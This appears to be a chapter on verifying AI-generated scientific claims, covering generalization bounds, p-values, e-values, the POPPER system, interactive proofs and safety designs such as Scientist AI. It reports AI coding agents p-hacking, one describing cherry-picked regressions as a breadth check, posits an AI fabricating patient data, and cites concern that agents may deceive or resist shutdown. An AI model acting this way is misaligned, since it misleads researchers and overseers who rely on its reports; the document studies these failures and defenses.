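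Suppose an AI system wrote down a million formulas in advance and reported the one that did best on these 10,000 asteroids. Its result is probably partly luck. To allow for that, we give each formula an error probability of 0.001 divided by a million, so that all million bounds hold together with probability at least 0.999. Then ln(1/δ) becomes ln(10⁹), about 20.7, and the margin grows to about 0.032. The best formula's 3% error rate on the sample now supports a claim that its true error rate is at most 6.2%. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of candidates only through the logarithm, and three times as many asteroids would bring it back to 0.019.

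This works only for a list fixed in advance. A system that revises its formulas after seeing its results will soon write one that wasn't on the list. We can deal with this by counting every formula the system could have written. With 60 symbols, including a blank, there are at most 60¹⁰⁰ formulas of up to 100 characters, and the margin for all of them together is about 0.144. The bound is loose, but it holds even for a formula the system fitted to these same asteroids. This agrees with Hitchcock and Sober, since accommodation does little harm when the theory is short and the data are plentiful. Testing the finished formula on another 10,000 asteroids is usually better, because it brings the margin back to 0.019.

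The guarantee covers only observations of the kind we sampled. All the asteroids orbit the Sun, so a formula that omits the star's mass could pass and then fail around a lighter star, as one of AI-Descartes's formulas did. The bound is also on an average, so the 3% of misses might include every asteroid that passes close to the Sun. Measuring 100 asteroids 100 times each doesn't count as 10,000 independent observations. If the telescope distorts every reading in the same way, a formula that matches the distorted readings will pass. A good score also doesn't explain why a law holds, whereas a derivation from known theory can.

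### What a passed test is worth

A p-value is valid if, when the hypothesis is true, the chance that it is α or less is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. Suppose again that Kepler's law predicts a period of 8 years for a new body and the measurement has a typical error of 0.1 years. A measured period of 8.25 years is 2.5 typical errors away, which gives a p-value of about 0.012, so we would reject the law at the usual threshold of 0.05. A measured period of 8.05 years gives a p-value of about 0.62, which means that if the law is true, we would see a deviation at least this large 62% of the time, not that the law has a 62% chance of being true.

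The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges the evidence from a pass by the severity of the test, meaning how unlikely the hypothesis would be to pass if it were false. The test here passes any measurement between 7.8 and 8.2 years. If the body's true period were 7.95 years, Kepler's law would pass about 93% of the time, so the pass is hardly any evidence against an error that small. If the true period were 7.5 years, the law would pass only about once in 700 tries, so the pass is good evidence that the law isn't wrong by half a year. With a measurement ten times as precise, an error of 0.05 years would be as easy to detect as an error of half a year is here.

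A proposer who wants a theory to survive can choose a noisy instrument or a small sample. The p-value will be valid, and the theory will probably pass. To judge the result, a reader needs to know the smallest error in the theory that the test would probably have caught.

Mayo also uses severity to sort good accommodations from bad ones. Someone who calculates the average of a class's test scores has built the hypothesis entirely from the data, but the hypothesis could hardly fit if it were false. Leslie Kish described a bad case in 1959, a study that compared many experiences of infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found some high correlations. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce some. Even 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 64% of the time.

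### AI agents that search for significance

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a small p-value and reporting only that one. It used to take a researcher some effort. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often AI coding agents do it. They simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants and recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and debt, after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them. They told the agent to explore the data and give a team "one compelling, defensible finding" for planning its next study.

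| Agent | Simulated trials with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If there were no real effect, a test chosen in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would give one about 60% of the time, so some of the agents probably varied more than the outcome. The instructions also let them choose subgroups and the details of the regression.

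The agents did roughly what the prompt asked, and it encouraged them to discuss how exploratory their finding was. But a reported p-value of 0.03 is still badly wrong if the agent would have found something in almost any dataset. The pattern also appeared with real data. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of cases on data from three published economics studies, after the researchers had shuffled who received the treatment or made up a treatment that never happened.

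The tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs that Luna had written on new datasets with no effect, the programs detected an effect only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time. The problem was using the same data to choose the test and to run it.

An agent may pick the strongest of several results without recognizing that it is doing so. In an analysis of immigration and support for the welfare state, Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", though it described the extra regressions in its log as a check on breadth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved better on data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, declining to lead with the strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." Yet the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so good conduct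 on one task is a poor guide to conduct on another.

Since an agent is a program, one can run it again, which isn't possible with a human analyst whose memory of the data can't be erased. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and record how often it picks the original analysis when that analysis gives a p-value at or below the reported one, and how often it picks it overall. The ratio of the two rates is the selection multiplier λ, and the corrected p-value is

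p_corrected = λ × p_reported

In the minimum-wage data, Luna found that a higher minimum wage added about three employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. In 3,000 reruns, it chose the same analysis 12.6% of the time when the result looked favorable and 7.2% otherwise. This gives a correction factor of λ = 1.72, which raises the p-value to 0.043. The upper confidence limit on the corrected p-value is 0.052, so the result no longer clearly passes the 0.05 threshold.

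In the simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it also made real effects harder to find. An effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time was detected only 50% of the time after the correction. For 19 of 99 datasets, no rerun chose the original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate. The method also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". In the minimum-wage example, they used a stronger model to compare the analyses, which helps, but the reader has to trust that model. The method can't correct for a person who changes the instructions after seeing a result.

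People sometimes press AI agents to find a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff analyze online experiments, in which random groups of users see different versions of a product. In some sessions the agent suggested dropping days with unfavorable readings. Some experimenters asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result, and this occasionally worked. The operators now audit finished sessions for such requests.

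Findings about how particular models behave go out of date quickly, though. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reported that agents told to adopt pro- or anti-immigration views reached matching conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects of immigration and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, the effect disappeared. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) similarly found, in 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, that an anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The percentages in the table may soon be out of date too, but any agent that sees the data before it chooses an analysis can distort a p-value.

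The traditional remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. It protects much less when the data already exist, since someone can have an agent try a hundred analyses in an afternoon, then register the one that worked. For studies in which a language model does part of the analysis, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can have tested the plan on it beforehand.

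### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Even an honest researcher with a single analysis can reject a true hypothesis too often by checking the p-value as the data come in. If the hypothesis is true and the researcher applies an ordinary 5% test after each equal batch of data, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false rejection is about 8% with up to two tests, 14% with up to five and 19% with up to ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false rejection is eventually certain.

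E-values remove this problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If a bettor turns one dollar into 50, either they were very lucky or something is wrong with the hypothesis. The quantity W from the asteroid example is also an e-value.

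The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under a rival theory divided by its probability under the theory being tested. Suppose that under Mendel's laws a parent passes a certain gene variant to half of its offspring, and someone claims the true share is 80%. An offspring with the variant gives an e-value of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and one without it gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If Mendel is right, the two cases are equally likely, so the expected e-value is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1.

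To combine evidence, we multiply the e-values as they arrive. Say the first two offspring have the variant, the third doesn't, and the next seven do:

| Offspring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the variant? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| e-value | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
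| Running product | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.02 | 1.64 | 2.62 | 4.19 | 6.71 | 10.74 | 17.18 | 27.49 |

The researcher rejects the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which the product passes at the tenth offspring. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the researcher can stop at any point, for any reason, without raising the chance of a false rejection above α.

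To prove this, let e₁, e₂ and so on be e-values, each with expected value at most 1 given everything observed before it, if the hypothesis is true. For any number N, consider a bettor who starts with 1 and quits when the product of the e-values reaches 1/α, or after N rounds. Each round multiplies the bettor's money by that round's e-value, or by 1 if the bettor has already quit. Since the decision to quit depends only on earlier results, no round can raise the expected amount, so the bettor's final money has expected value at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it is 1/α or more is at most α. The bettor ends with that much exactly when the product reaches 1/α within the first N rounds, so the chance of that is also at most α. Since this holds for every N, it also holds without any limit on the number of rounds.

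This result is called Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville. It holds no matter who claimed the share was 80%. If the proposer had claimed 20%, each offspring with the variant would have cut the stake to 0.4 of its value, and the chance of wrongly rejecting Mendel's one half would still have been at most α. A bad proposal only makes it harder to reject one half. Rejecting one half doesn't establish 80%, since 90% would fit these ten offspring better.

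This flexibility weakens the result. If the researcher had planned on exactly ten offspring, the ordinary p-value for nine or more with the variant would be 11/1024, or about 0.011. The e-value of 27.49 corresponds to a weaker p-value of 1/27.49, or about 0.036. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that someone who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a threshold below 1/α, but going past that maximum may break the guarantee.

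E-values don't protect against choosing the analysis after seeing the data. The proof requires the bettor to place each bet before knowing the outcome. A bettor who could wait for each outcome would double the money every time, turning one dollar into 1,024 after ten offspring, regardless of what the offspring had inherited.

### POPPER

POPPER, a system from Stanford and Harvard, uses e-values to let AI agents test hypotheses written in plain language. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works:

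1. A design agent receives a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system). It works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is false, and proposes a test of that. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables, but not the data.
2. Another language model judges whether the proposed test is relevant and discards it if it isn't.
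3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running product. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise the design agent proposes another test, until the budget runs out.

The system's name is slightly misleading. Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own theory, but this system tests the claim that there is nothing to find and counts refuting that claim as support for the theory. A vague hypothesis can do well under this procedure, since saying that one thing "regulates" another is compatible with almost any connection between them.

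The conversion in the published example matches the formula e = 1/(2√p). This is a valid e-value because the average of 1/(2√p) over all p between 0 and 1 is exactly 1. For ZAP70, with α = 0.1 and therefore a threshold of 10, the rounds went as follows:

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
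| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | about 30.8 |

The paper gives no e-value for the third round, but its final product of 30.78 comes out only if a failed test counts as 0.5. Counting it this way is cautious because it makes validation harder.

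Huang and colleagues prove that the chance of validating a false hypothesis is at most α, under three assumptions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, each test's null hypothesis must be true. Second, each e-value must be valid given the data used before it, and the agents' training must not have involved the data. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on results so far.

The guarantee was tested by shuffling the columns of real datasets so that there was nothing to find. With α = 0.1, POPPER running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly validated 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of hypotheses on three benchmarks. The paper describes all three rates as below the 10% limit, but the first is slightly above it, by a margin well within the noise. On unshuffled data, POPPER validated between 58% and 64% of the hypotheses that the benchmarks count as true. Replacing e-values with Fisher's method, an older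 way to combine p-values, raised the false validation rate to between 17% and 31%.

Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did the same job as POPPER on one benchmark. POPPER was 9.7 times faster, and its accuracy was not significantly different from theirs. With nine people, the study could have detected only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that POPPER and the experts are equally accurate.

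The proof protects against a bad proposer, but the agents that design and run the tests can break its assumptions. When Huang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER wrongly validated 78% of hypotheses on the interleukin-2 benchmark, even though the theorem and threshold were unchanged. Removing the relevance check raised the figure for Sonnet from 8% to 34%. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but Luna, a much newer model, still found effects in data that had none.

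The ZAP70 example shows how the first assumption can fail. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both typical of T cells, a kind of immune cell, so a tissue with many T cells will show more activity of both, even if neither affects the other. The second test could then count as evidence for a false hypothesis. The relevance checker is meant to catch this, but it is a language model. It rated 85% of a sample of 90 proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

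The assumption about training is doubtful too. POPPER's data came from public databases that biologists have written about for years, and a model trained on their papers may be able to predict which tests will succeed before it proposes them. The shuffled datasets couldn't reveal this problem, because shuffling destroys the relationships the model might have learned.

Huang and colleagues found that the most common cause of POPPER's failures, at 36%, was an agent misinterpreting a p-value. In 17% of failures the test didn't follow from the hypothesis, and in 9% the agent carried it out incorrectly.

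## Can claims about data be checked without trusting the AI that analysed them?

POPPER's guarantee holds only if its agents design and run each test properly, and someone who sees only the final e-value can't tell whether they did. Repeating the whole analysis would show whether they did, but it may take as much data and computing as the original. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked on methods that need less of both, in which a party with few resources questions a powerful party that it doesn't trust.

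### Questioning an untrusted prover

Suppose you are colour-blind, and someone claims that two balls that look the same to you have different colours. You hold one in each hand, put both behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and show them again. Then you ask whether you swapped them. Someone who can see a difference will always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

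This game is an interactive proof. Computer scientists call the party who makes the claim the prover and the party who checks it the verifier. An interactive proof needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with small probability, however clever or dishonest the prover is.

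The coin toss has to stay secret, because a prover who saw it would always answer correctly. A Lean proof is a single message that the kernel checks, with no coin toss. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, compare it to the certificates that cryptographers use.

In these proofs the verifier usually has the whole object the claim is about, such as a formula. A claim about data is harder to check because it concerns a population, and the verifier has only a few random observations from it.

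### Is this model close to the best available?

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study a prover who has trained a model on a large amount of data and a verifier with a small sample from the same population. The verifier can easily estimate the model's error rate, using the same bound as for the asteroids. It is much harder to tell whether an error rate of 15% is the best that any model of this kind can achieve, or whether another could achieve 2%.

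Let L(h) be the error rate of a model h, and L(H) the lowest error rate within a class H of models. The class is α-PAC verifiable (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if there is a protocol that works for every population and all positive ε and δ:

- With an honest prover, the verifier ends up with a model that satisfies L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- With any other prover, the verifier accepts a model that violates this bound with probability at most δ.

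If some model in the class is known to be nearly perfect, the verifier only has to test the proposed model on a few observations. Otherwise the prover has to show that no other model in the class does much better, even though the class may be infinite.

For example, suppose each model in the class declares a patient ill if a blood marker, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at or above some cut-off. The prover proposes a cut-off of 0.5, which is wrong for 10% of patients. Half of these are ill with a marker below 0.5, and the other half are healthy with a marker of 0.5 or more. Any lower cut-off still misclassifies the healthy 5%, and any higher one still misses the ill 5%. So every cut-off has an error rate of at least 5%, and the proposed one has at most twice the error rate of the best.

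Goldwasser and colleagues call the description of these two groups a certificate of loss. The verifier checks it by estimating the size of each group. The certificate doesn't rule out a cut-off with an error rate of exactly 5%, which is why the guarantee has α = 2.

The protocol becomes useful when there are many cut-offs, say one for each of d clinics:

1. The prover chooses a cut-off for each clinic from its own data and works out the two groups for each.
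2. It sends the verifier the cut-offs, the boundaries of the groups and the share of all patients in each group. Together, the shares imply that every model in the class has an error rate of at least some number ℓ.
3. The verifier estimates the error rate of the proposed model on a few fresh patients and rejects it if the rate is clearly above 2ℓ.
4. The verifier draws more fresh patients, sorts them into 2d + 1 groups (two per clinic and one for everyone else), and tests whether the counts fit the claimed shares.
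5. If they do, the verifier accepts the model.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers cut-offs with an error rate of 30% when the best possible rate is 10%. To pass step 3, it has to claim that ℓ is about 15%. A correct certificate can't put ℓ above 10%, so the claimed shares must be off by at least 5 percentage points in total, and step 4 will probably expose this.

Step 4 needs a number of patients roughly proportional to √d, while learning the cut-offs without help takes a number proportional to d. With 10,000 clinics, √d is 100. The verifier needs fewer patients because it doesn't have to estimate each share separately. Among d equally common groups, two patients from the same group start to appear after about √d draws, just as 23 people are often enough for two to share a birthday. If the true shares differ from the claimed ones, the pattern of these repeats changes.

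Under the published bounds, the verifier's sample grows like √d·log(d)/ε⁶ and the learner's like d/ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the verifier needs a smaller sample than the learner only when there are tens of billions of clinics. Goldwasser and colleagues believe a better test would replace ε⁶ with ε². Their bound for the honest prover to produce the certificate grows like d³.

Better protocols can reduce the verifier's work only so far. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier needs on the order of √d observations for any class of models with VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. For some classes, the prover hardly helps. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, every item has the label 1, and each model wrongly gives half the items the label 0. The best model makes its mistakes on the rarest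 items. To judge a model, the verifier has to find out which items are rare, which takes about as many observations as learning a good model.

Sometimes the prover has a better kind of access to the data than the verifier. For example, a laboratory may be able to run any experiment it likes, while the verifier only has results for randomly chosen cases. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for such cases in which the verifier asks the prover for many results, including some the verifier already knows, without revealing which ones. A prover who often lies will get one of these wrong.

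### Claims about the data themselves

An AI system may also claim that a population has some property, such as containing a certain number of species. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of proofs for such claims. For a population with N categories, estimating how many occur, or how evenly they are spread, takes close to N observations. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that about √N observations are enough with the help of an untrusted prover. Their later paper *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers a wider range of properties, but the soundness of its method depends on a cryptographic assumption.

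Oded Goldreich notes in his comments on Chiesa and Gur's paper that a one-message proof can save at most a quadratic factor, for example by reducing N to √N. Interactive proofs can save exponentially more, but only if the verifier keeps its random choices secret.

For some claims, a prover doesn't help. For example, the verifier needs about √k observations to check that all k categories are equally common, with or without a prover. That claim specifies the whole population, so the verifier can work out for itself what an honest prover would answer.

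*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the opposite claim, that the categories are far from equally common, is much easier to verify. The verifier needs only a constant number of observations, however many categories there are, whereas without a prover it would need nearly as many as there are categories.

A protocol of this kind can work like the game with the balls. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and sends the prover either a real observation or a category picked uniformly at random, and the prover must say which it is. If D is the distance between the data's distribution and the uniform one (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of categories), the best possible prover is right with probability (1 + D)/2. If they play 20 rounds and the prover needs at least 16 correct answers to pass, an honest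 prover passes 99.7% of the time when D is 0.9, and no prover passes more than about 2% of the time when D is 0.1. The verifier uses ten observations of its own on average.

Canonne and colleagues consider a company that wants to convince a buyer that its dataset contains something interesting without revealing the data. For a scientist, the protocol would show that there is a pattern to explain, but not that a proposed explanation is right.

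### Cheaper tests of a finished model

Some recent work reduces the effort needed to check how well a model performs, and it also applies to formulas that make predictions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) separates the effort of collecting a case from the effort of finding out whether the model got it right, which may require an expert's judgment or a physical measurement.

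To tell 91% accuracy from 90%, the verifier needs on the order of 10,000 fresh cases. It can send them all to the prover, which reports for each one whether the model was right. The verifier compares the average with the claim, then checks a few hundred random cases itself. To raise the average by one percentage point, the prover has to misreport at least 1% of the cases, and 300 random checks would miss all of those only about 5% of the time.

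The prover can do most of the examining, but Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid the 10,000 fresh cases unless the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. Another exception is artificial data from a generator that both parties can run. The verifier then needs only a few hundred cases, but the claim is about what the generator produces.

Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, remove the need for a conversation. An analyst who puts k questions to a dataset, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, needs a sample that grows like √k to avoid overfitting. If the analyst publishes the questions and answers as a certificate, the list is fixed, and a reader can check all the answers at once on fresh data. The sample the reader needs grows only with log k, as it did for the million asteroid formulas. By Hoeffding's inequality, about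 4,300 observations are enough to check a million averages of quantities between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 99.9% confidence.

A reader can check the certificate against data from their own population. If it passes on a rural hospital's data, the result is valid for that hospital's patients, wherever the analyst's data came from. Checking takes less data than redoing the analysis, but the reader still has to repeat much of the computation.

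### Checking the program and the run

Other methods check the analysis itself. Hoare logic is used to prove that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds when it finishes. For example, if x is a whole number before a program sets y to 2x, then y is even afterwards. Kawamoto and colleagues extended this to statistics in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (2022). In their version, the first condition is what a statistical test requires, and the second is what its result justifies the analyst in believing.

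For Student's t-test, which compares two averages, the starting condition is that the observations are independent and come from two bell curves of equal width. The final condition gives the error rate for concluding that the averages differ. If a program runs two such tests at the 5% level and reports a difference when either succeeds, its error rate may be almost 10%. Because the logic is sound, nobody can use it to prove that the rate is at most 5%.

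Their tool *StatWhy* (2024) applies this logic to programs in the language OCaml. The programmer writes down the conditions, and the tool passes the resulting formulas to SMT solvers, programs that check logical and arithmetical statements automatically. Most scientists analyse data in Python or R, so the tool could check few existing analyses as written. It also can't check whether patients' blood pressures follow a bell curve, so the programmer has to state that as an assumption, which at least lets a reader see it. Verifying a program also doesn't rule out that an AI agent tried a hundred and kept the best one.

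A machine can also check that the reported code produced the reported number from the stated data. The simplest way is to publish the data, the code, the software versions and any random seeds, and let others rerun the analysis. They can confirm that they have the same version of each file by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that changes if the file changes. Reruns would have caught many of the wrong numbers that Lee and colleagues found in papers by AI agents.

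Rerunning the analysis may take too much computation, or the data may be confidential. In either case, the party that ran it (the prover) can supply a cryptographic proof that a particular program, given data with a particular fingerprint, returned the reported number. *Distributed Security* (2026) describes such proofs as a way to establish trust between parties with no earlier relationship. Many of them are argument systems, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power (*State of the Art Report*, 2023).

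Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving a computation correct does not show whether the data were skewed. Even with good data and a correct computation, the training may have produced a poor model.

### Ten thousand patients who don't exist

Suppose an AI system makes up 10,000 patients with a random number generator and presents them as real. It reports that the cut-off of 0.5 is wrong for 10% of them and concludes, with 99.9% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 11.9%.

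The report passes every formal check. The program meets its stated conditions, and anyone who reruns it gets 10%. The fingerprints match, Lean accepts a proof of Hoeffding's inequality, and a cryptographic proof confirms that the program ran on exactly these data. The invented patients satisfy the independence assumption better than real ones would, since real patients share doctors and infect each other.

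This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the patients are real but all come from a specialist hospital, where other doctors have already filtered out the doubtful cases. The cut-off is wrong for 10% of these patients and 25% of the general population, but all the same checks pass.

A verifier who tests 100 randomly chosen people from the general population would expect about 25 errors. If the true error rate were 11.9% or less, the chance of 25 or more errors would be below one in a thousand, so even this small sample would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. The test doesn't help if the AI system also supplies the 100 people, or if they come from the same specialist hospital.

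Every protocol for checking a claim about data needs some observations that the prover neither supplied nor altered, and they have to come from the conditions that the claim is about. A verifier with no observations of its own sees only the prover's messages. If the claim is false of the actual population but would be true of another, a dishonest prover can send exactly what an honest prover would send about that other population. The verifier then accepts the false claim as often as it would accept the true one, so the protocol can't be both complete and sound.

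In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment, based on records of about 96,000 patients from a company called Surgisphere. Journalists compared the study with Australia's national death count and noticed that it reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the country had recorded 67. Rerunning the analysis wouldn't have revealed this discrepancy. The company blamed a misclassified hospital. It then refused to give independent auditors the full data, and three of the authors retracted the paper in June.

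### Where the observations come from

Canonne and colleagues ask how a buyer could already hold a large random sample of the data it is thinking of buying, as most earlier protocols assume. A scientist who wants to check an AI system's claim has the same problem. Three precautions can help:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed data, which a third party withholds until the prover has fixed its model and analysis | Fitting the model, or choosing the test, to the data that will judge it | The data may be false or come from the wrong population |
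| Signed instrument records, in which a device signs each reading with a secret key and adds a time and a serial number | Inventing or altering readings afterwards, or leaving some out unnoticed | Someone may point a working instrument at the wrong thing or tamper with the device |
| Advance registration, which makes the hypothesis, the test and the sampling plan public beforehand | Changing the question after seeing the answer, or hiding a study that failed | The researchers may invent data that fit the plan |

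The sealed data must also be data the AI system can't have seen in training. Couteau and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the verifier collects its cases after the model is final.

The precautions work better together. If the signed records are timestamped after the registration, a reader knows that nobody tried the analysis on those data before registering it. The invented patients would have no signed records from the blood analyser. The specialist hospital's records would all be genuine, and only a sampling plan that names the general population would show that the study included the wrong patients.

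A prover can still pick convenient cases within a published plan. For artificial data, Couteau and colleagues suggest taking the random seed from a public value that nobody can predict, such as a lottery result. The same method could be used to choose which patients or asteroids to measure after the prover has committed to its claim.

These precautions shift trust to whoever holds the sealed data, builds the instruments and runs the registry. Most of them have less reason than the prover to favour a particular result, but a hospital that holds sealed records of its own treatments might be an exception. Claims about planets are easier to check in this respect, since anyone with a good enough telescope can make a new observation without the prover's help.

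## Can an AI that states its theories explicitly be relied on more safely?

A language model can give reasons for an answer when asked, but nothing guarantees that those reasons produced the answer. Several groups of researchers want to build AI systems around explicit theories that people and programs could check before relying on the output. Their main motive is safety, since a capable system might have goals that its developers never intended.

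### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI that explains the world and does not act in it. They worry that an AI agent with almost any goal may deceive people or resist shutdown, because staying switched on and gaining power would help it reach that goal. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Both work with probabilities, which should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

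LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for its core, the Predictor.

The Predictor learns from records that separate what someone said from what is true. If a company writes that its drug is safe, the training data record that the company wrote this, and "the drug is safe" becomes one hypothesis that might explain why. Another is that the company wants to sell the drug, and the Predictor has to weigh the two against the rest of the data. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone would reach by starting from fixed prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the records. A second component, the Explainer, can propose statements relevant to a question, and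 the Predictor then assigns them probabilities.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. A guardrail then compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. Suppose the chance of some serious harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system doesn't answer and 1 in 100 if it does. Answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 101, which raises the log-odds by 4.6. If the guardrail's threshold is 3, the system withholds the answer.

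The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would carry too high a risk of a specified harm even behind the guardrail. The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the honest posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss and define two numbers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C limits the factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

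probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

This follows because the share in every band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The argument therefore depends on two numbers, R and C, which the paper argues are small but does not measure. It argues that R is small because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, which random settings would hardly ever produce, and that C is small because training never rewards consequences. But training routinely finds things that random settings hardly ever produce, such as networks that write good English. The bands partly answer this objection, because good English lowers the loss and C compares only Predictors with similar loss. Something else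 about training might still favour dangerous Predictors, and it will take experiments to find out.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, which can be wrong about the world. If the data contain no hint that a chemical is toxic, an honest Predictor will underestimate the harm and the guardrail will let the answer through. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their claim, along with misuse by people and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. They also list requirements for the step that turns documents into records, but give no algorithm for it.

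### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that can work even if nobody understands the AI system itself. They need three components, which a self-driving van can illustrate:

- The **world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A van that brakes at b metres per second squared from a speed of v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. On a dry road, b is at least 8.
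- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. The van must always be able to stop within the 25 metres that its sensors cover.
- The **verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Here the proof has to show that the software never drives faster than 20 metres per second, since 20²/(2 × 8) = 25.

A neural network could drive if a simple verified program capped its speed. Where a full proof isn't feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability that the system violates its specification.

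"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if it were built successfully. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and above them are models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws. Explicit theories matter in this approach because people can't audit a world model that they can't read.

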